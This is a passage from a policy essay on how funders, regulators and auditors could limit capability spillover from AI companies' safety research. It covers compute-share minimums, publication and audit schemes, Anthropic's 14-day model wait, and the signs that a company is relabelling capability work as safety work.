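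Governments have stronger sanctions but can be slow to use them. Under the 2025 order on biology, violators could lose access to federal life-sciences grants for up to five years. In EcoHealth's case, the US health department cut off funding in May 2024 and imposed a five-year ban in January 2025, more than six years after the progress report at the centre of the dispute.

The foundation should penalize groups for concealment or broken conditions, not for an unexpectedly large spillover. If a group lost its funding whenever it reported a gain above the estimate, other groups would learn to choose tests that detect no gains. The foundation should instead pay the group for the work it has done, count the extra days against its own budget and revise its estimates for similar projects. It cannot undo the spillover, because a company that reads the published paper has no agreement with the foundation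 and can use the idea freely.

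## Applying the limit inside AI companies

An AI company can use its own safety team's discoveries before they are published. Suppose the team building the code checker works at a company instead of a university. The engineers who train the company's next model share the team's chips and much of its code. They could add the checker to their training within days, and nobody outside would find out. No funder can hold back a payment, and there may be no publication to delay. Enforcing a spillover limit therefore requires checking how the company uses its compute, staff and code.

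The compute is hard to divide even in theory. Gan notes that Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing described its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which the company directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Outsiders have had no good way to check promises about such a pool. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share.

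### Minimum shares of compute

Under the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal, a company would eventually have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for transparent safety research, leaving at most 5% for building stronger models. It could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. The group models these shares as taking effect once AI can do all of a company's software engineering.

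*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion, and that by one estimate less than a third of it went to serving customers. A 70% minimum would more than double that share.

The customer minimum also limits the damage if the safety share fails. The table assumes that the 70% is already in force and that the company uses all the compute it may spend on capabilities. The fourth column applies the AI Futures Project's assumption about spillover, which amounts to a leak of one fifth of the safety share.

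| Stage | Safety share | Left for capabilities | Effective capability share if a fifth leaks | Effective share if all of it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 5% | 25% | 26% | 30% |
| Full rule | 25% | 5% | 10% | 30% |

Even a company that secretly spent its whole safety share on capabilities could not put more than 30% of its compute into them. If the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, as in Gan's scenario, this cheating would make capability research about 10% faster during the trial, but almost two and a half times as fast under the full rule. This is a strong reason to start with a safety share of about 5%, as the AI Futures Project suggests.

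The trial is meant to show whether the share can safely rise. The AI Futures Project would have regulators track the capabilities of each company's models, including internal ones, on something like the Epoch Capabilities Index. That measure is too coarse. Even a doubling in the speed of progress takes months to show up on it, and a complete leak during the trial would change the speed by only a tenth. A trial could run for a year and look successful because nobody could detect the leak. Regulators would also need estimates for individual projects.

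A company could also try to get around the customer minimum by selling compute to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data, then buying the data back. Or it could train on records of how customers used its models. The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data.

### Publication as a substitute for judgement

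The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably tell safety research from capability research, so under its main proposal an auditor would check that a company had published the work, not what the work was for. The company would have to publish the results of everything it ran on its safety share. It would also have to publish all the code, except for parts approved in advance for withholding, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions. The auditors would have the full records and instructions to make sure that any capability progress was published.

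Requiring companies to publish is meant to remove the motive for cheating. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million in compute and produces a training method worth $30 million to the company if nobody else has it, but only $6 million if all its competitors do. The company would gain $20 million by running the experiment if it could keep the method secret, but would lose $4 million if it had to publish.

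That reasoning is weaker once the minimum is compulsory. The company then has to spend the $10 million on published research anyway, so the cost of the compute is no longer a reason to avoid the experiment. If a published safety result would be worth only $2 million to the company, the training method, worth $6 million, is still the better choice. Publication makes disguised capability research less attractive, but a company with no strong interest in safety might still prefer it. The auditors and everyone who read the results would at least be able to see this happening.

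Full publication can also make safety research less useful. A company that had to release every line of code would keep its production code out of its safety experiments, so researchers would study models unlike the ones it sells. Letting the company redact code solves that problem but weakens the deterrent. If a discovery depends on a model's architecture, competitors may not be able to use it without the withheld code, so the company keeps most of the advantage.

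### Auditors who estimate the gain

The AI Futures Project considers a second scheme competitive with the first. The company would keep its safety research private. Outside auditors would verify that the compute went to safety and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability insights in its best models. Regulators would then adjust the minimum based on that estimate.

This version depends on auditors' judgement, which publication was meant to replace. The auditors would have to understand the research well enough to challenge the people who did it, and the company would have a strong incentive to understate any capability gain. But safety researchers could work on production models without exposing them, and regulators would get an estimate of spillover, which publication alone doesn't provide.

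A more basic drawback of compulsory publication is that it gives any spillover to every competitor. How much this matters depends on who made the discovery. Suppose a company three months behind the leader develops the code checker, which would advance the strongest models by 1.3 days. If the company keeps the checker to itself, it catches up by about a day, and the most advanced models arrive no sooner. If it has to publish, the leader can use the checker too, and the frontier may move by the full 1.3 days. If the leader makes the discovery, the frontier moves whether or not the leader publishes, and publication mainly helps the others catch up, which could make the race tighter.

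Publication reduces total spillover only if it prevents enough capability research to outweigh this wider use. If it doubled the average effect of each discovery, it would have to prevent more than half of those discoveries. That is plausible when a company deliberately disguises capability research as safety work. It is much less plausible when a team looking for flaws in software finds a good training signal by accident, because the team was not seeking the capability gain.

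Publication is therefore better against a company that cheats, while auditors' estimates are better for handling honest spillover. A regulator could make publication the default and have auditors estimate the capability gain before each release. For the few discoveries with a large gain, the auditors could let the company withhold the method on condition that it did not use it in training for, say, a year. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, by contrast, auditors would insist that capability progress be public. But this arrangement would at least keep the gain from everybody, including the company, as long as the people who knew about it respected the condition.

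Published research is also available to other countries. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China in raw capabilities by roughly four to eight months, and it considers releasing algorithmic secrets less attractive for the United States alone than as part of an international agreement. That is partly why its domestic proposal covers only safety research. It adds that how much the United States would lose by releasing the secrets depends on whether Chinese companies would steal them anyway.

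### Counting mixed work as capability research

In November 2026 two members of the group suggested another way to treat mixed work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log every job they run, sort the jobs into capabilities and other work, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. A cap would apply to the capabilities category, which would include any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improved safety. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive speed-up in AI progress by a year.

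This resembles a zero rule, but the penalty is milder. The company could still build the code checker, as long as it counted the work against its 15%. But mixed projects would then compete with ordinary capability research for scarce compute, and most would probably lose. A company might drop the checker, with its 30 days of safety progress, to make room for another training experiment. Setting aside a small part of the capped share for mixed safety projects would reduce that risk.

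Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition of capability work. They think the exact wording matters little, provided that nobody can classify work with large capability gains as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to supply a definition that companies could not get around by reframing their work. They want it to be simple enough for reasonable experts to apply in the same way, and they would rather count a harmless project as capability work than miss a harmful one. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all their requirements, but it would leave no room for safety research outside the cap.

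The definition also counts work that uses little compute as negligible. That is sensible for slowing a whole company down, but it is the definition's weakest point for spillover, because an idea can take little compute to find and still be valuable to use. Any rule that measures only compute would have counted human feedback, one of the best-known cases of spillover, as negligible, because applying it to the largest GPT-3 model took less than 2% of the computation used to train the model.

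### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic is trying a limit on how its models are used rather than on its compute. During the 14-day wait that Dario Amodei announced in November 2026, the company is to keep each new frontier model out of "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes this commitment and criticizes it as hopelessly inadequate. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's ideas to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks 85 would have been fairer. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

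A 14-day wait would slow AI progress as a whole only a little, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland similarly estimates a four-week delay to the automation of nearly all white-collar work, but both figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other.

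The wait is more interesting as a way to favour safety research. Anthropic's wording separates safety research from capability research by aim, so safety teams may use the new model from the first day. If the model makes researchers 20% more productive, safety teams gain the equivalent of 2.8 extra days of work (14 × 0.2) during the 14-day wait for capability teams. This is a small amount of differential progress, with little downside for the company.

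But a test based on the aim of the work doesn't limit spillover into capabilities. During the 14 days, Anthropic's safety researchers could use the new model to improve a tool like the code checker, and the improved tool might then help train the next model. The commitment would allow this as long as the work was aimed at safety. The US National Science Foundation's rule against projects whose safety gains come "primarily" from better performance has the same gap.

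Amodei's proposal for a law uses different wording. As Lifland quotes it, companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which each new model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities" of future frontier models. Read literally, this covers any use that makes later models more capable, whatever its purpose. A safety project that produced a small capability gain would break the law during the waiting period, which creates the same difficulties as a zero rule. Whoever drafts the law will have to choose between the two wordings or specify how small a gain must be to be exempt.

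Under the AI Futures Project's version of a wait, companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The project would ideally exempt safety research, but would drop the exemption if companies exploited it. It also suggests allowing safety research only on the transparent share of compute, so that a company could claim the exemption only for work it was going to publish. Anthropic could adopt a weaker form of this for its 14-day period by publishing, a few months later, a list of the safety projects that had early use of each model.

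### Who could check

Several outside groups now have access to AI companies. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

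More auditors should arrive soon. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, also advocates such steps. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

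There is no public sign that anyone has asked any of these evaluators or auditors to look at capability spillover. The nearest thing is Anthropic's plan, described in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to have evaluators from several organisations verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how it divides its compute. Evaluators could see from that division how much compute went to safety research, but not whether the research also improved the next model.

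Evaluators cannot simply add a question about which safety tools a company's training team uses. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR evaluator describes an earlier study of the risk that companies lose control of their AI. Every question had to be obviously connected to that risk, so METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of a door that might be unlocked. A question about safety tools would have been even harder to justify. Employee-like access should make it easier to learn which tools the team uses, but the agreement must still include spillover in the evaluators' scope.

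The standards due in January would be a good place to require each company to keep a register of safety projects, with an estimate of each project's capability gain and a record of which other teams use the results. The auditors would check a sample of the entries. The companies will hire these auditors themselves, and an auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract may hesitate to challenge its estimates. A regulator could reduce that problem by choosing the sample and receiving the findings directly.

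Competitors could help enforce the limit where the research is public. The METR evaluator thinks that researchers at rival companies have perhaps the most relevant expertise and the best incentives to report a violation. They would recognise capability research labelled as safety research faster than a government inspector. They couldn't do this under the auditor scheme because they would never see the work.

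### Signs that the limit is failing

The simplest way to evade the limit is to rename projects. Larsen and Dean give an example of a company's compute report in which 64% goes to capability research and 4% to other research. Suppose the same company reports 50% and 18% a month after a cap takes effect. A real change of that size would involve different data, new tests and new code. The log that Larsen and Dean propose records details such as the user, the model, the data and whether a job feeds into training. If the same people are running the same training code on the same data under another project name, an auditor can see that only the name has changed. The auditor should also ask what result would make the project a success, because a renamed project will usually still have a capability score as its target.

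Staff moves between teams are harder to judge. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects such as alignment. This probably helps safety a lot, since these employees know the company's models well. But they also know which discoveries would help their old teams, and some may go back. An auditor can compare staff lists every quarter and check whether people brought their old projects with them. When somebody returns to a training team, the auditor should check over the next few months whether that team adopts methods from the safety project. Banning such moves would be a mistake, because safety teams need people who understand how the company trains its models.

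The most direct evidence is a safety tool in the training pipeline. An auditor can search the training code for calls to anything the safety teams wrote, and go through the list of graders that reward the model. Finding the code checker there doesn't prove a violation, since many alignment methods work only if the company trains with them. The auditor should ask for the results of training with and without the tool. Companies often run this comparison anyway, and it estimates the gain at a scale no university could afford. A simple search would miss a tool that the company had rewritten from scratch, so the auditor should also ask the training team where its recent graders came from.

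Some compute may be missing from the log altogether. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) notes that a company could evade almost any limit on the inputs to AI research by using compute that nobody effectively monitors. An auditor can look for missing compute by comparing the logged hours with the hours the company's chips provide. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the log shows 6.5 million hours of work and 0.5 million idle, 0.2 million are unaccounted for. That is nearly 3% of the total, a serious gap if the company is allowed to use only 5% of its compute on capabilities.

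Under a publication rule, an auditor should also track how much a company redacts. If a company withholds 5% of its safety code in one quarter and 30% in the next, it may have started to use the exceptions to protect capability research. Or it may have moved its safety teams onto production models, which is what the exceptions are for. Reading a few of the withheld files would usually show which explanation is right.

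An idea that passes from one team to another in conversation leaves no trace in the code or the compute log. Auditors can interview staff, and legal protection for whistleblowers would encourage people to speak up. Auditors can also look for a model that is much better than its compute would predict and ask the company why. But companies find good ideas in many ways, and often nobody will remember where one came from. An auditor who reports that spillover was low should say that the estimate excludes ideas shared in conversation.

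When auditors find a relabelled project, the regulator can deduct its compute from the company's next capability allowance. The deduction has to be larger than the compute used, because some projects go undetected. If auditors catch one in four, it has to exceed four times the project's compute for the company to lose more compute than it gains, on average. A company with a 5% allowance that had hidden 1% would then lose most of its next allowance, which would matter more to it than a fine.
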